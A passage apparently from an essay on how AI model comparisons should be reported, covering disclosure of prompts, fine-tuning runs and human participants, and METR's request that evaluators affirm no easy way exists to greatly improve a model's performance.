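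Readers would see from the second entry that Model A may have an advantage. If the comparison includes people, McCaslin and colleagues also ask how many took part, what their backgrounds were, how the evaluators recruited and prepared them, and whether and how their test differed from the model's.

Cohen and colleagues already disclose much of this. They print every template and result, so readers know exactly how many prompts each model received, and they released their code and fine-tuned models. But they give only typical values for the fine-tuning settings and describe the number of runs per model as "several", so readers don't know how many fine-tuning attempts each model received.

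METR also asks evaluators to state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so. Such a statement would be useful in any comparison, and evaluators comparing two models should be able to make it about both.
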